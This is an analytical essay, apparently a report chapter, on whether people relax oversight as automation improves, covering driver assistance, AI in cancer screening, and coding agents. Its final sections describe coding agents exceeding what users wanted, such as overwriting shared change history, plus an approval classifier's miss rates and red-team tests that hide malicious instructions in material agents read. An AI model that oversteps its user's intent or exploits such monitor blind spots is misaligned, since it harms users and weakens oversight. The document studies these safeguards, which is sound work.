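Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), is also a Level 2 system, despite its name. In November 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would let people text while driving within "a month or two", after looking at safety statistics, according to Electrek. When asked on December 4 whether FSD version 14.2.1 allowed this, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Fortune, 2025).

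Musk's plan closely fits the definition of risk compensation, because he treated better safety statistics as a reason to let drivers pay less attention. But his statements don't establish how much Tesla relaxed the software's monitoring of drivers. EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025) reports that FSD still required constant attention, and that Tesla could suspend a driver's access after the cabin camera recorded five violations. To find out what changed, an independent tester would need to compare how long the old and new versions let drivers look at a phone before warning them, in similar traffic.

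Tesla also decides how strict the monitoring is without bearing all the consequences of a mistake. Texting while driving was illegal in 49 states, and EVXL notes that the driver, not Tesla, bore the legal liability. Regulators could still act against Tesla over lax monitoring. A federal investigation of FSD covered 2.88 million cars, and Axios reported in April 2026 that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was escalating its inquiry after a series of crashes. The investigation alone does not establish that the software or its monitoring was at fault.

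The statistics a manufacturer uses to justify less monitoring need careful comparison. Crashes are less common per mile on freeways, so a system that people use mainly on freeways will look safer than it is. Cicchino cites Goodall (2024), who adjusted Tesla's published figures for this and found a smaller difference between driving with and without Autopilot than Tesla had reported. That study predates version 14 of FSD, which may be much better. At least one insurer seems to think FSD reduces risk. Digital Insurance's *Auto insurance shopping growth slows to 3%* reports that Lemonade planned to cut its per-mile rates by about 50% while customers had FSD on. An insurer loses money if it underestimates risk, but it may also offer a discount to attract customers. The lower rate also gives customers a reason to use FSD more.

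Many manufacturers had weak driver monitoring before Tesla's announcement. In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of Autopilot, FSD and nine other systems "poor", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024). IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that many cars did not adequately check whether drivers were looking at the road, and that many reminded them too late or too gently.

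Manufacturers can also design automation to keep drivers involved, for example by letting them make small steering corrections without switching it off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey in which owners of cars that allow this were 40–48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. People may not behave as they say they would, but the result suggests that changing the automation itself could increase vigilance.

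### Emergency braking and driverless cars

The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much stronger than the evidence for partial automation. Cicchino reports that it reduces rear-end crashes by up to 50%, and IIHS president David Harkey told Reuters that it reduces collisions with pedestrians by 30%. These figures come from crashes on real roads, so they already include the effect of any extra risks drivers took because their cars could brake for them. Any such compensation left much of the benefit intact.

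Newer versions of the technology also seem to help. A March 2026 HLDI study of driver-assistance packages on Mazdas found that the best reduced insurance claims by up to 39%. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* reports that the most noticeable added reductions came with front braking that detects pedestrians and rear braking, which prevents many parking-lot collisions. The average claim became more expensive, but CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026) attributes this to the cost of replacing sensors and a drop in cheap, low-speed claims. The increase is therefore not evidence that people drove more dangerously.

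Emergency braking gives drivers little opportunity to relax because it does nothing until a crash is close. They still have to steer, control their speed and watch the road. Most will seldom notice it working, and relying on it for routine stops at red lights would be unpleasant. Hedlund's conditions for compensation are therefore met less fully here than with partial automation, which takes over the tedious part of driving and frees drivers to do something else.

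Driverless taxis avoid the problem because nobody in the car has to supervise the software. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS reported that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were themselves rear-ended 40% less often. The drop in being rear-ended counts against the worry that cautious self-driving cars simply shift crashes onto the people behind them, as early anti-lock brakes may have done.

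The comparison covers 2021 to 2024 and includes only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. The 68% difference implies about four per million for human drivers. Researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes to count, and they excluded 577 of the 736 crashes involving automation across all companies. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if they had wrongly excluded more than 130 crashes of its driverless cars.

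CBT News cites an IIHS estimate that human drivers fail to report half of their property-damage crashes and a third of their injury crashes. To the extent that the human crash rate omits these, the study understates Waymo's advantage. The data provide little evidence about deaths, however, because American roads have just over one death per 100 million miles.

The results are also limited to Waymo, because the researchers didn't have the mileage needed to calculate other companies' crash rates. Cruise, a former competitor, had 50 reportable crashes in the data, but that number alone can't show whether its cars were safer than human drivers. Waymo had another 25 crashes while a person was supervising the automation. Without a comparable crash rate for supervised driving, the study can't show whether removing the supervisor made Waymo's cars safer or more dangerous.

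Neither emergency braking nor driverless taxis require a person to watch a machine that rarely makes mistakes. With emergency braking, the person drives and the machine serves as a backup. An office could similarly have employees decide claims and use an AI model to flag possible errors, although employees might become careless if they expected the model to catch everything. Driverless taxis are closer to letting the model decide claims alone, which makes sense only if the model is accurate enough without review.

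Removing the driver also leaves the company with decisions that used to depend partly on the driver's attention. Waymo has to decide when a software update is ready, which streets its cars can handle and how quickly to enter new cities. Its advantage over human drivers was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in another location, so success in one place doesn't guarantee it elsewhere. CBT News reports that Waymo kept expanding into new cities despite several recalls and federal scrutiny of particular incidents. More driverless trips would still reduce crashes if they replaced human driving and Waymo's crash rate stayed below that of human drivers, but the company would have to keep measuring its rate as conditions changed.

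## Cancer screening and other clinical uses

Medicine provides evidence on highly trained professionals who work with AI every day. Hospitals record what doctors find, and cancers that appear later reveal some of what they missed. Some studies suggest that AI makes doctors less attentive, but in a large Swedish trial, radiologists using AI spent less time reading scans and did not miss more cancers.

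### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. A meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials found that this assistance raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

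*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied how doctors who had become used to AI assistance performed without it. Four Polish centers installed the AI in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those done on days without AI in the three months after. They excluded each center's first 100 colonoscopies after installation to give doctors time to get used to the AI. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

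| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After installation | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After installation | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggested that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

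If AI caused the fall, reduced attention is a more likely reason than lost skill, although the study's title refers to "deskilling". The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and Budzyń and colleagues themselves thought that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in three months.

The results with the AI switched on give reason to doubt that AI caused the whole fall. An earlier randomized trial had found that this AI raised detection by about 20%, which would have taken the original rate from 28.4% to about 34%. But doctors using the AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, although the difference from the original rate was not statistically significant. The doctors may have relaxed so much that the effect outweighed the AI's benefit, an offset of more than 100%. Or patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find.

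The mix of patients changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Adjusting for age and sex can't remove unrecorded differences, and the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had a colonoscopy. They also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have been a more direct measure of effort.

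Chance may also have contributed. The two centers with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if they had just had an unusually good three months. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

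### Later studies of colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after researchers took it away. The researchers analyzed 5,013 colonoscopies to measure how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
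|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval excludes a fall in the odds of detection as large as the one in Poland. But the AI hadn't helped them find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it.

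The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors still used AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had lost it completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggested that any harm might disappear after AI is removed, which would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of skill. However, most hospitals that buy AI intend to keep it, so their doctors are more likely to be like the Polish doctors, working without it only now and then.

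A Japanese study came closer to the Polish situation. From 2021 to 2023, a hospital had AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues compared 2,356 colonoscopies done there with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving there, while those with low rates showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues pointed out that three years of practice could have improved doctors' skills and hidden some harm from AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

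For most patients, whether AI improves results overall matters more than how well doctors perform without it. The US Veterans Health Administration tested this by randomly choosing which of its hospitals and clinics received AI devices. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 without them. Doctors didn't have to use the devices, and the researchers had no record of when they did. The figures for facilities with the devices therefore include colonoscopies done without AI, and would reflect any loss of attention during them.

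This design also avoids a problem that Budzyń and colleagues raised about earlier trials. If doctors become less careful on days without AI, a trial in which the same doctors work both with and without it will exaggerate AI's benefit. At the Polish centers, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both rates were below the 28.4% recorded before AI was installed. In the veterans study, the comparison facilities had not received the devices, so doctors there couldn't have become less careful by relying on them.

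A quarter of the 124 doctors surveyed at the facilities with AI worried about relying on it too much. Jason Dominitz, the study's first author, compared AI to a backup camera, which could prevent accidents while drivers have it but might make them more accident-prone without it. It is also uncertain whether finding more adenomas will lead to fewer cancers. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomized trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, and that many of the additional adenomas are tiny. In a non-randomized comparison reported by HMP Global Learning Network, 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer 6 to 36 months after a colonoscopy in the "AI era", down from 0.21% in an earlier period. Other improvements in care could explain some of that difference.

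### When doctors receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured how wrong suggestions affect radiologists. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) for signs of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

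| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This gap combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The radiologists knew that no patient would suffer if they made a mistake, so they may have been less careful than at work.

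A more accurate AI could reduce mistakes even if radiologists followed it blindly. In the experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating in 54.5% of those cases, or about 16% of all cases. If a better AI were wrong in only 5% of cases, and these radiologists trusted its record enough to accept every suggestion, they would give a wrong rating in 5% of cases. These figures don't show whether they would make even fewer mistakes working alone.

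AI can also mislead doctors by failing to mark something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cancers without AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included unusually many AI errors, but it suggests that readers treated unmarked areas as safe.

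An AI may miss a finding because nobody asked about it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 written radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a dangerous second problem, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. When asked to report everything important, the models nearly always mentioned the second problem. When asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, they mentioned the second problem in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. A hospital that installed a model excellent at assessing nodules could become less safe overall if its radiologists stopped looking for anything else. In a smaller test, a second AI that checked for omissions found all of them.

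Language models can mislead doctors even after the doctors have been trained to use them. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviewed, 44 doctors who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the other. The trial didn't include untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped.

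Doctors seem to be misled about as easily by people as by AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed diagnoses to a similar extent whether doctors thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Shin reports that in such an experiment with chest X-rays, doctors who received inaccurate advice performed about 40% worse than those who received accurate advice, regardless of the advice's stated source. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to accept advice.

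Doctors can also gain little from good advice. In a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed complex written cases with or without access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Those with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or counted the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes how such double counting can make an informative AI harmful. For example, a doctor who has already read a blood test may treat an AI's diagnosis as independent confirmation, even though the AI relied on the same test.

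The experiments with wrong advice show how much damage can follow when doctors fail to catch an AI's errors, but they don't show that a better AI makes doctors less likely to catch them.

### Fewer readings in Swedish breast screening

Sweden's MASAI trial tested a deliberate reduction in radiologists' work. Under standard practice, two radiologists read each mammogram. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and on higher-risk mammograms the AI also marked suspicious areas.

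*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader. That works out to about 110 readings per 100 mammograms instead of 200, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44% reduction in reading workload that the researchers measured.

A cut of this size would be dangerous if it caused radiologists to miss more cancers, so the researchers counted interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results:

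| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial. The researchers decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening only if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more. The best estimate was a 12% decrease, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial met its target but did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75, compared with 89).

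Radiologists in the AI group did much less checking by design, not because they had become less vigilant. Before the trial began, the researchers decided how much reading to cut, and they kept the second reader where the AI estimated the highest risk. They also planned a safety analysis after the first 80,000 women and followed participants long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed. When review gradually lapses in an office, nobody chooses which checks to drop or finds out what happened afterward. The trial also tested selective automation in practice, although a person still read every mammogram.

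Individual radiologists may still have become less attentive, perhaps by reading low-scoring mammograms more quickly. They knew the scores, so the results already include the effect of any such change, and screening with AI still found more cancers than standard screening. This is consistent with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, because an AI that is usually right can improve radiologists' results overall even if they often follow its wrong suggestions.

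The smaller workload may still have cancelled some of the AI's benefit. The trial had no group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the AI's help, so nobody knows how many more cancers, if any, the second readers would have found. If they would have found more, Sweden gave up part of a possible safety gain to save radiologists' time. That could well be a good trade. Gommers, quoted by AJMC, said radiologists could use the time for other clinical work, which might shorten patients' waits.

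Routine screening programs have also found more cancers with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, while the reading workload fell by a third. In Germany, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and about the same share of women in both groups had to return for more tests. These comparisons weren't randomized, so differences between the groups of women could explain some of the gains.

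The Swedish result doesn't justify every reduction in reading a hospital might choose. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that a hospital determines how much work it saves when it sets the risk score above which a mammogram gets a second reader. As long as at least one radiologist reads each mammogram, the saving can't exceed 50%. In a Danish simulation, the saving was 62.6%, so some mammograms would presumably not have been read by any radiologist.

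A hospital that gets a better version of the AI might be tempted to raise the threshold or drop the last human reader. This could be reasonable, but the hospital would have to measure the results again, and it could take two years for all the interval cancers to appear. The Swedish trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have harmed the patient) or deaths from breast cancer.

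Some medical AI already works without a human reader. Sánchez describes a trial of software that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. In 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. These results met targets the researchers had set in advance with the US Food and Drug Administration. Clinic staff don't have to stay alert for the software's rare mistakes, but someone still has to check whether it keeps working as well as it did in the trial.

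### Monitoring after installation

An individual doctor can rarely tell how well an AI performs across a whole hospital. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes a later study of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model identified only 33% of sepsis cases and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could see individual false alarms, but they received no alert when the model missed a case.

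A hospital could have found a problem this large by checking a fairly small number of cases. Suppose a vendor says its model catches 80% of sepsis cases, and a hospital looks up its last 20 confirmed cases. A model that caught 80% would flag ten or fewer of them only about 0.3% of the time, while a model that caught 33% would typically flag six or seven. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take far more cases, so a small hospital might have to combine its data with other hospitals' data.

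Hospitals in the Epic case seem more likely to have lacked a check from the start than to have gradually abandoned one, so the case is weak evidence of risk compensation. Records of how often the same hospitals tested their models before and after an upgrade would be better evidence of whether monitoring falls as models improve.

Local testing may decline as models improve, because managers may see less need for it when a vendor reports higher accuracy, especially if the previous test found nothing wrong. But the vendor's figures come from other patients, and a model can perform worse in a hospital with different equipment or a different mix of illnesses. An improvement in the vendor's tests may justify less checking of individual cases only after the hospital has confirmed that it holds for its own patients.

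Hospitals also need to check whether a model predicts the right thing. Obermeyer and colleagues used data on 49,618 people to audit software that helped choose patients for extra care. The software used past medical spending to measure how ill patients were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software chose too few Black patients. In a simulation that replaced spending with a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The original software predicted costs accurately, so a hospital that monitored only that accuracy would have missed the problem.

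Legal claims may give hospitals a stronger reason to monitor. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Daniel Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims where AI may have contributed to the harm. Sokol recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, and that they give a reason beyond the AI having recommended it. A hospital could compare these records with patients' outcomes to see whether doctors question the AI too rarely after an upgrade.

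## Coding agents and the decline of human approval

A coding agent is an AI model that writes software, runs commands and changes files with little supervision. Until August 2026, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, by default asked all users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users could answer each permission prompt, write rules approving some commands in advance, or turn the prompts off. Anthropic records these choices, which makes coding agents the largest recent source of evidence on people giving a model more freedom.

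### More freedom with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with the company's models. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Some of this difference may be because people who use a coding agent 750 times trusted it more from the start. Manual approval was also still the default at the time, and new users may have taken a while to change the setting.

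Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concluded that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the increase as small, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

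Users can interrupt an agent more often without supervising it more closely. A user who sees every command in advance can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

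The longest stretches that Claude Code worked without stopping (the top 0.1% of turns) also grew, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, though the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. Better models alone should have produced a jump with each release, but the increase was smooth, so users' growing experience, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed. Better models may still have mattered, because users can take weeks to discover what a new one can do. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing rapidly.

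From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Fewer interventions look like a sensible response to a better agent, since staff have less to correct when it makes fewer mistakes. The figures don't show whether staff also missed a larger share of the mistakes that remained.

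### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. If the two figures are comparable, the refusal rate fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%.

The two figures may not be comparable, because Anthropic didn't say which users or dates either one covers, and users were changing which prompts they saw. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

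These changes should have lowered the approval rate. Rules remove routine commands from the prompts, so a larger share of the remaining commands are questionable. The users who switch prompts off are probably those who would have approved nearly everything. But better models propose fewer commands worth refusing, which raises the approval rate. The increase could therefore reflect less careful users, better models or a different way of counting.

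A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, either. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands. Approving a bad command may also do little harm if the user can undo it. In the February study, only 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public programming interface appeared to be irreversible.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A rejection may only mean that the user wants something different, but the rate suggests that people read plans more carefully than commands. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, likewise thought that many people had been approving commands mostly without thinking. Finding out whether they would stop a dangerous command would require a test that shows them one.

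### Handing approval to another model

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, uses a second model, called a classifier, to approve commands. The classifier receives the user's instructions and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block each action, then reasons more carefully about those it would block. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without the classifier's approval. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

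At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described auto mode as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. Auto mode's classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents at Anthropic, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%.

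In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, it might interpret a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the shared record of earlier changes. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully checked every action.

Five months later, the company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless users had already chosen another setting. In October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans. It still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

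### People and the classifier face the same commands

Anthropic justified the new default partly with an experiment on 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the vendor was measuring how they responded to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

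The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct how the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The two safeguards were close substitutes. Without the classifier, the testers stopped 143 commands. If they had behaved the same way alongside it, they would have stopped only six that it missed. They caught about 5% of the commands the classifier allowed and nearly 15% of those it blocked, so the classifier's misses seem to have been harder for people to recognize too.

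The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change. This fits the laboratory evidence on fatigue and rare targets. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random, and the people who worked through more prompts may have been hastier to begin with.

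The experiment probably understates how well people in some jobs catch dangerous commands. The testers had no project of their own to protect and were there to code, not to look for attacks. A programmer responsible for a bank's payment system might read commands more carefully. But the dangerous command was unrelated to the agent's behavior, whereas a real agent's mistake may follow plausibly from the user's request. Such mistakes could be harder to catch for both people and the classifier, which did worse on the 52 real cases in March than on these commands.

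Anthropic didn't report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in this experiment. That rate matters because a classifier that blocks nearly everything would also block most dangerous commands. The 0.4% figure from March suggests that false alarms are rare, but the company has changed the classifier since then.

If the result holds for real work, the classifier leaves a large safety margin. It let through 116 dangerous commands, while the testers let through 910, so agents would have to attempt almost eight times as many before the classifier let through as many as the testers did. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a program). That extra work alone would use up little of the margin. But users may also leave agents alone for hours or give them access to more important systems, which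 could make each remaining failure more harmful.

### Checks outside the company

Anthropic was testing its own product and profits when people use it more, so outside checks matter. It worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which added artificial attacks to records of real coding sessions. After Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic improved the classifier, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret, so the gains were not limited to the examples Anthropic had seen.

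A second company, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. It tested 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had few left to block. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's automated reviewer checked its actions. The attacks predate a new version of that reviewer, which could change the result.

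Anthropic commissioned this work from Trajectory Labs. Their results support the claim that the classifier stops many attacks, but not that it does better than people, because neither company tested human reviewers.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own mode. More importantly, the figures cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 in auto mode. Such harm would then have occurred in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions per 100,000. Anthropic would need to publish the flagging rates to rule out this possibility.

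### Code review when output doubles

Besides answering permission prompts for single actions, programmers review finished changes before adding them to a program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90% of the company's pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

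The company as a whole had 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

Percentages alone make it look as if people were reviewing less. The next table converts them into approximate counts per 100 pull requests the company originally had, assuming the starting percentages also applied in early 2025.

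| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 150 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The company's reviewers wrote comments on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. He and colleagues also found that the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Human review effort increased but didn't keep up with the amount of code, and the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The median change had also grown from 35 to 61 lines, so each one took more work to review.

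The company's quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests it accepted fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Much of the old review may have been unnecessary, or AI reviewers may have replaced it successfully.

However, neither measure is a good test of escaped errors. A stable acceptance rate is weak evidence because the company had made acceptance easier by approving some changes automatically. Programmers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and they may repair a mistake instead of reversing it. Reversals per developer also rose, though more slowly than developers' other work. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledged that their measures could miss defects, outages and code that would be difficult to maintain.

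Human review seems to have declined mainly because of the volume of work, not because reviewers trusted a safer model. Three major model releases fell within the study period, but the researchers couldn't separate their effects from the general rise in AI use. They found that AI-written pull requests were no less likely to get human review than others by the same developer in the same month, and received about 9% more human comments. If reviewers had simply trusted AI more, they would probably have treated its code less critically.

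Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors appropriately, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for much of it.

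The human review rate for "fleet operators", the heaviest users of agents, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Even before using agents, these developers received less review than others. In projects active throughout the period, their rate fell only to about 40%. This suggests that part of the overall decline came from new projects, which may never have had strict review.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reported that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those written by people, even though projects merged the agents' pull requests faster. Comment counts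 can overstate human attention if they include those by bots, which wrote about half of the comments at the company that He and colleagues studied.

### Lost, changed or transferred

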